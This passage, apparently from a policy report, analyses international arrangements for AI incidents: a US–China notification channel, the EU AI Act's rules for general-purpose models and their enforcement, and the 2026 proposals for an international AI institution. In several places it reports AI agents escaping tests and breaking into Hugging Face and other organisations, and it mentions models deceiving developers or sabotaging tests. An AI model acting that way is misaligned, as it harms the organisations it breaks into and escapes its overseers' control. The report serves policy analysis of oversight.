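Analysts disagree about how much these meetings are worth. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks they served China's aim of prolonging the talks. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, so China got little relief. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. McGuire's reading seems better, since both sides kept competing and still found it useful to keep talking about accidents.

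### What the channel still lacks

Neither government has published a definition of a reportable incident. The experts interviewed by VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the governments to notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face happened in China, it would meet Triolo's threshold but might well not meet Chan's.

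Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report its own attack, so in practice the channel would carry reports of accidents. But the receiving government cannot be sure whether an incident is an accident or an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. A notice would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim complained, but after the Hugging Face break-in the victim spoke first.

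Another difficulty is that Bessent's wording refers to each country's own models. Many Chinese models have open weights, so if a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know. The health regulations partly avoid this problem by also asking states to report risks they discover outside their territory. An AI channel that accepted reports from the victim's government as well as the developer's would cover more incidents.

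The contents of a report are also undecided. By analogy with the nuclear convention, a useful notice would include when the incident began, what kind of system was involved, which networks it reached, whether it has stopped and how to block it. Instructions for blocking it would be the most useful part to the other side and the most sensitive. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about, and a description of those flaws precise enough to defend against them could also help an attacker. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects such information. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks who will be at each end of the channel.

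Both governments also need their own companies to report incidents to them. Triolo says that each would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. The European Union already requires such reports for the largest models. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but the reports go to a state office rather than to the federal government, which handles relations with Beijing. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly concern an operator's own network and may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's.

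This groundwork can take years. The health regulations required every country to be able to detect and assess outbreaks by 2012, but in 2014 only about a third of members said they could.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose filling these gaps with a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the two countries' maritime talks, which began in 1998 and are meant to prevent accidents between their navies and air forces. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular and the scope is narrow.

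The maritime talks are an ambiguous precedent. China cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routine exchanges between technical staff might keep an AI channel in use between crises, but either government could still refuse to answer.

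### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Speed of agreement | Cost to sovereignty | What the reporting state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | Five months from accident to adoption | A duty to report, but the state judges what is serious, and reports on weapons are voluntary | Help, some control over the story, and warning of other countries' accidents |
| Health regulations | Two years from SARS to adoption, ten from the start of talks | A 24-hour deadline, and the WHO may use unofficial reports | Advice and help, at the risk of travel bans |
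| US–China channel | About nine weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to an agreement in principle | Almost none yet, because neither side has published binding duties | A chance to show that an accident was not an attack |

The US–China agreement came fastest but settled the least. The nuclear convention is more impressive because within five months it specified what to report and to whom, and it bound the state that had just caused the accident. It also dealt with a narrower problem than the health regulations did, because a radioactive release is easy to recognise, whereas an outbreak may look like ordinary pneumonia for weeks. AI incidents are probably more like outbreaks in this respect.

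For the United States and China, the main benefit of reporting AI accidents is a lower risk of escalation. A country that reports a reactor accident mostly wants help and goodwill, and it does not expect its neighbours to mistake the fallout for an attack. But an AI agent that entered a foreign power grid by accident could look exactly like an attack, so even bitter rivals have a reason to report it, as long as the other side believes them.

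### Why notification is easier to accept than inspection

After COVID-19, an independent panel set up by the WHO recommended giving the agency's experts access to outbreak sites at short notice. Neither the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations nor the pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025 included this, although the same governments had accepted a 24-hour reporting rule two decades earlier.

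A state that reports an accident decides what to say, and it usually reveals something that others partly know or will soon discover. Inspectors visit even when nothing has gone wrong, and they may see things unrelated to any accident. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and secrecy is therefore much less severe for accident reports than for inspections.

States can also notify each other of accidents without bargaining over the technology itself. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries regularly exchange information, with neither having to make concessions in return for the other's action. It would handle export controls separately and postpone limits on model releases until the two sides trust each other more. Trump could therefore agree to an incident channel while tightening chip controls and promising not to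 slow AI development.

But notification works best where other countries can detect an accident themselves. Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident, and a public bulletin and the WHO's searches revealed the outbreak in Wuhan. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces that the victim can find. If a model deceives its developers or sabotages a test inside the laboratory, nobody abroad will see it. A public registry of incidents, which some scientists called for in 2026, would also miss such events unless companies reported them.

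## The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, companies that develop the most capable AI models already have to report serious incidents to a common authority. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question these companies, test their models and take a model off the European market. The law covers all 27 member states, and no other group of states has given a shared body comparable legal power over frontier AI.

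Most international texts on AI have no legal force. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, has the support of 193 countries but binds none of them (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies as well as governments, and national parliaments do not have to pass their own versions first.

### Who supervises what

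In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha describes the Act as essentially a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

General-purpose models come under separate rules, which only the Commission enforces. It set up an AI Office in 2024 to do this. The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT or Claude, from an AI system, the product someone builds with it. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

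| What | Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | GPT, Claude or Gemini | AI Office |
| System from the same company or group as its model | A developer's own chatbot | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| System built into a very large platform or search engine | An assistant inside a social network | AI Office |
| System that another company builds on a model | Hiring software from a firm that rents a model | National authority |
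| System that an EU institution uses | A translation tool at the Commission | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Member states pooled their authority to make these rules and delegated much of the enforcement to the Commission. Governments voted on the Act by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto. The European Parliament also had to agree. The Commission decides individual cases. It must consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model, but it does not need their consent. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

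### Duties above 10²⁵ operations

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. *Article 51* of the amended Act, in the European Commission's edition, puts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in this group unless its developer can show that it is an exception.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the strict duties would apply.

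A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will reach it. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, which is useful now that compute has become a poor guide to ability. The Commission can change the threshold and is reviewing it, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

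*Article 55* gives the developers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

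Developers of less capable general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

### What the Commission can do to a company

The Commission normally starts by asking questions. A formal request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not enough, or there is reason to suspect a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 92*, it can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or access to the source code. Draft procedural rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

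Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Commission can also make a company's own promises binding and close the case.

The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Like the High Authority for coal and steel, the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers as well as for breaking the main rules. It can also fine them for refusing access to a model.

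The Act includes notification, inspection and binding decisions from the ladder of authority set out earlier. It does not require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a general-purpose model. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it cannot stop a company from training it in California or selling it in Asia.

### Why the member states agreed

The best-documented motive is protecting the single market. Smuha explains that the EU feared member states would start writing their own AI rules, which would divide that market. Some had already begun to explore this, according to the Act's opening recitals (its statement of reasons). The Act's legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market, and it stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless it expressly allows them. A government therefore lost some freedom to regulate AI, but its companies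 could sell in 26 other countries under the same rules.

Scarce expertise was a second reason to share the work. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies pay them very well. If 27 national teams had competed for these people, most of the teams would probably have been weak. Many governments struggled even with their simpler tasks under the Act. Their delay in setting up national authorities was one reason the EU gave in 2026 for postponing the high-risk rules.

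Member states also had more leverage over foreign companies by acting together. About 80% of AI technology came from outside Europe in 2025, according to Demokraatti's *Suomalaiskomissaari Demokraatille* (2025). A company could stop serving Estonia and lose little revenue, but it would be more reluctant to leave a market of about 450 million people. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

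The second and third motives are partly inferred from how the Act divides the work, although both fit that division well. Most member states were followers in the participation condition and had no lead in AI to give up. They also did not have to create a new authority from nothing, because the Commission had enforced competition law against foreign companies for decades and the Court already existed to check it.

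### The dispute of November 2023

The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of these models. By October 2023 negotiators were close to agreeing on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

At a meeting on 10 November, diplomats from France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for these models, and Parliament's representatives walked out. The three governments then circulated a joint paper that proposed regulating how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. Developers would publish basic information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

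France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had raised €105 million within weeks. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder, and he campaigned against strict model rules. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced a funding package of about $500 million on 6 November, with Bosch and SAP among its backers. Italy had no comparable company, but its industry minister had hosted his French and German counterparts in Rome the previous week to coordinate on AI.

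Industry was divided, though. An association of small European technology companies wanted binding duties for model developers because, without them, a small firm that built a product on someone else's model would be responsible for faults it could not see or fix.

France, Germany and Italy had bargaining power because they needed only one more country to block the AI Act in the Council. Four governments can block an EU law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented about 47%.

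The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 36 hours of talks. It kept binding rules, but the heavier duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed that level, and perhaps Google's new Gemini, but Mistral's models had not. Open-source models were exempt from some documentation duties unless they posed systemic risk. Companies could also use a code of practice to show compliance, which preserved some of the self-regulation the three governments had wanted.

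President Macron complained three days later that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France held out until days before a vote on 2 February 2024, when all 27 governments supported the text.

Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. This annoyed some members of the European Parliament who had listened to appeals to protect an independent European champion. Later in 2024, Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build the largest models. The protection that France had won for Mistral was also temporary, because the threshold stayed the same while developers trained larger models.

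This dispute is better evidence of how leading states behave than the final vote. France and Germany resisted common rules as soon as they had companies that might reach the frontier, and accepted the rules once the heaviest duties fell almost entirely on American firms.

### Military and national security uses

The 2021 draft excluded AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments widened the exclusion during the negotiations to cover defence and national security. Article 2(3) of the final Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for these purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. The governments relied on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state.

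The Act excludes only systems built "exclusively" for an army or an intelligence service. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies still has to follow the Act for the civilian product.

As with Euratom, governments accepted shared supervision of civilian technology but kept control of military uses. The AI Act's exclusion is vaguer, though, because governments can disagree about whether software for border control or surveillance serves national security. Civil liberties groups objected to it for that reason.

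### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the law.

The safety chapter requires companies to decide in advance which risks they will accept, write a report on each model for the AI Office, and usually let outside experts test it. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which Article 55 does not.

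| Incident | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company had until 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began, to send its first report. The code therefore does less to discourage slow detection than slow reporting.

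Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The Trump administration asked the EU in April 2025 to abandon the draft code, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reported. Most of the large American developers signed anyway. The binding duties would apply to them whether they signed or not, so refusing would have gained them little.

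### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postpones those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the delay to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the final version sets fixed dates. It also weakens a duty to train staff in AI and bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

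The same law gives the AI Office more power. Before the amendment, the Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. It now has exclusive responsibility for supervising these systems, including when the system and model come from different companies in the same group. The amendment extends this responsibility to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, particularly in sectors that already have a specialised regulator.

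For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can carry out on-site inspections, investigate companies and impose fines, including repeated penalties until a company complies. The Commission is also responsible for any outside approval these systems need before they go on sale. A national authority can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

Through the Omnibus, the member states postponed the rules that their own authorities were meant to enforce and moved more enforcement to Brussels. Haas might have recognised this shift as spillover, since it is awkward for Brussels to supervise a model while 27 national authorities supervise the same company's chatbot. But the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to turn the code of practice into generally valid rules.

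Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The EU therefore began enforcing its rules on frontier AI well before its rules on hiring software, even though it added the model rules to the Act last.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, as planned. In its guidance for companies, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail.

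On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

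By then the Hugging Face break-in had made safety more urgent. Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude model broke into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, which gave the model real internet access. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

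Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

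An important weakness in the EU's reporting system appeared within months. Companies were legally required to report incidents and risked large fines, yet the regulator still could not tell how many had happened. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help when a company knows about an incident and doesn't report it, but not when nobody at the company has noticed it.

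The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November. It planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which cites people familiar with the matter. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was studying the answers. As of early December, it had not fined any developer under the model rules or restricted any model.

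Any case will probably depend on an exemption for research. The Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission could argue that a company failed to assess the risk of its own experiments, though no court has yet ruled on how the two provisions interact.

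### Overseeing models built elsewhere

Critics say the EU has pooled oversight of an industry that is mostly located elsewhere. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued in May 2026 that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered the Commission a new model with advanced hacking abilities. But after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. The British AI Security Institute had already tested it, although Britain is outside the EU and the institute relies on companies' cooperation.

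The May episode happened before the Commission could use its enforcement powers. Since August it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. A fine can make a company more willing to cooperate, but an American company must still obey American law. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU had to wait months to test Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

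The AI Office is also small, with about 125 employees for all its tasks, including 38 whom the Commission announced in July. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the law leaves Europeans unprotected while companies develop and test models. They also regret that the EU dropped a plan to make it easier to sue AI companies for harm.

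The Commission rejects these criticisms. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Virkkunen told a Finnish broadcaster in August that loss of control was one of the most serious security risks and that the EU had taken it into account (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). In October she said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI that escapes control and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, as the news site Arab48 reported.

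Virkkunen is right that the Act formally covers rogue AI. The Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must address, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Her claim that the tools are sufficient is harder to accept, because the Commission has not yet used the strongest ones and has admitted that it does not know how many incidents occurred.

She also argues that foreign companies take European rules into account, which helps Europe set standards for everyone. The code of practice supports this, because the large American developers that signed it would find it expensive to run separate safety procedures for Europe. But companies can also withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans lost access to the models, while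 Meta kept developing them.

The Commission has confronted American technology companies before, fining Google €890 million in July 2026 under a separate law on digital markets. President Trump accuses the EU of using such laws to target American firms, so proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to retaliation against European exports. If European exporters lost business over a dispute about AI safety, governments that supported the Act might press the Commission to settle.

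## The proposals of 2026 for an international AI institution

The European Commission can keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but it has little say over one that a company trains and uses elsewhere. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked governments to consider a body with a wider reach.

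### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The joint statement, the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
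3. UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which agreed duties or consultations begin. The leaders did not propose a specific level. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call also does not create an agency or make testing compulsory, so governments would still have to negotiate all three.

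The third demand is modest, even as a goal. A body that "enables" verification might only approve methods for others to use. A body that "convenes" states could call a meeting about a dangerous model but not stop anyone from training it.

Basing the thresholds on ability avoids relying on compute, which newer training methods have made a poor guide to what a model can do. But someone has to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. If this depends on the developer's own tests, the company could delay a meeting of governments by testing late or not very thoroughly.

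Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the call, saying that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already use European law and laws against hacking to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. He is probably right about the delay, given how long nuclear inspection took to develop. But prosecutions come after the harm, and they would do little for a country whose courts cannot reach the company.

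### Who signed

The call had 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which helps explain why some accounts refer to 22 countries. The other countries were Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open to others, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later.

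Most of these are middle powers or small states. None of them leads frontier AI, so they had almost no advantage to give up. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country signed because AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. Singapore also has a safety institute that develops ways of testing models. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, its digital minister was pleased that OpenAI had mentioned the institute in an article on safety standards. A country with a good testing institute can expect more influence in a body that relies on tests than its size alone would give it.

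Canada signed too, but it is unclear how much the country will do. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that its prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

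The United States and China did not sign the call. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France as the other important AI countries missing from it.

Reports conflict on whether France has endorsed the declaration. No French leader is among the first signatories, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported on 24 September that France still had not signed. It suggests that France may have wanted to launch its own text, which President Macron did in November. France supported the general aim. It called a UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, where its foreign minister asked for worldwide governance of the technology. According to the Bulgarian site Taralej, Macron also proposed an international organisation when he received Pope Leo XIV in Paris,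 to prevent a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models.

### Losing access to American models

The summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, gave governments reason to worry about safety. Disputes over access to American models also gave them reason to want a say in how frontier AI is overseen.

In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, citing national security. On 12 June the company took the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply. Anthropic said the potential security issue the government had raised did not justify the order. G7 leaders met in France three days later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of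 such models, but called the order "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for France's AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

Britain had a similar problem. Until October, the United States blocked Britain's AI Security Institute from testing new American models early. Britain is a close ally, and its institute was already testing models that the European Commission could not get, so other countries' testers had even less reason to count on access.

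Before June, a middle power could reasonably assume that its companies and hospitals would be able to buy the best American models even if it stayed out of any agreement. Few countries had the computing power to replace those models quickly, so these disputes made staying out look less safe and a shared institution more attractive.

But the same fear can push a government closer to Washington. At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries or companies access to restricted American models. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A country that hopes to be selected has a reason not to annoy the United States over global governance.

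The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure AI supply chains, including chips and raw materials. On 15 November its members signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and reducing excessive dependencies. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

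Britain, India, Japan and South Korea signed this declaration but had not been among the first to sign the Finnish–Norwegian call. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed both, so the pattern doesn't show that the other four stayed out of the call to please Washington. Norway also joined the group, hoping to gain economic security and value creation (the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). Most middle powers could ask for shared oversight while also seeking a better place in the American supply chain.

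### The Paris Call and the national institutes

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

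Reports differ on whether Japan signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes it among the signatories, while BetaKit and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan name only the six. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that she supported exchanging risk assessment methods but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign.

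The Paris Call is more practical than the Finnish–Norwegian one. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the main promises:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control.
- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
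- They will improve early warnings of serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and make sure they can shut their systems down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

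All of this is voluntary, and the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The EU's experience supports him, since its picture of incidents is incomplete even though reporting there is compulsory. A standard format for test results could still help governments compare models, which is hard when each company tests them in its own way.

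An existing network of national AI safety institutes and similar bodies would do much of the work. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024, and it later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders included the United States but not China. The institutes have tested models together and compared their methods, partly to find out why different teams get different results.

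The network's members pool their expertise but almost none of their authority. The network cannot report a government for poor supervision or require a company to hand over a model. When the United States blocked early British testing, it showed how little membership guarantees. If the network became the technical staff of an international institution, governments would have to give it a right of access that most of its members lack even in their own countries.

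### Building together or closing the market

Governments without leading laboratories can also try to increase their power. A blueprint published at Oxford in November 2025 proposed pooled development, in which several countries would combine their money, computing power and researchers to build advanced AI. This would be common ownership, the last step on the ladder of authority, but among countries without leading laboratories.

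A joint project would give its members independence, since no other government could cut off their access to the model and they could set its safety rules themselves. But a partial effort may be worth very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitive project costs 60 a year and that each of ten countries values a secure supply of its own at 10. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays 6 and gains 4. With only six members, each pays 10 and gains nothing. The project therefore needs at least seven members for each to gain, and each has to believe that enough of the others will stay.

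A country would also do better to stay out if it could use the finished model anyway, because it would gain 10 without contributing. The members could prevent this by denying outsiders access, but many of them complained when the US government did the same.

National champions make such a project harder to start. France has Mistral, and Canada announced an investment of $1.6 billion in Cohere shortly before it signed the Paris Call. Both governments would have to decide whether a joint laboratory should absorb these companies, buy from them or compete with them. The partners would still need advanced chips, most of which American companies design, so the United States could slow the project by restricting exports. In the 1950s, the United States similarly blocked France's attempt to get uranium enrichment technology from Britain.

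The other option is to admit models to a market only after they pass safety tests. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, demanded this in September. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, also wants licences for AI development, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. He asks every country to adopt these rules immediately, without waiting for an international body.

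Countries acting together could make the threat much stronger. If passing the tests costs a developer 5% of its revenue through delays, it will ignore a country that provides 2% of that revenue, but it should comply if countries that together provide 20% set the same condition. The EU can already act as such a group under the AI Act.

But the June dispute showed how much these countries want the models. A government that protested when the United States cut off its access would struggle to convince a company that it was ready to cut itself off. The threat would be more believable if governments refused only new releases and left models that had passed the tests on sale, because users would keep what they already had.

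Conditional access also cannot control what a company does before it sells anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. A country can make following safety rules during training a condition of sale, but it would need inspectors or honest reports to know whether the developer complied.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July, two months before the Finnish–Norwegian call, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Ten of the founding members are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*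 (2026). The others include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Venezuela and Cuba. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

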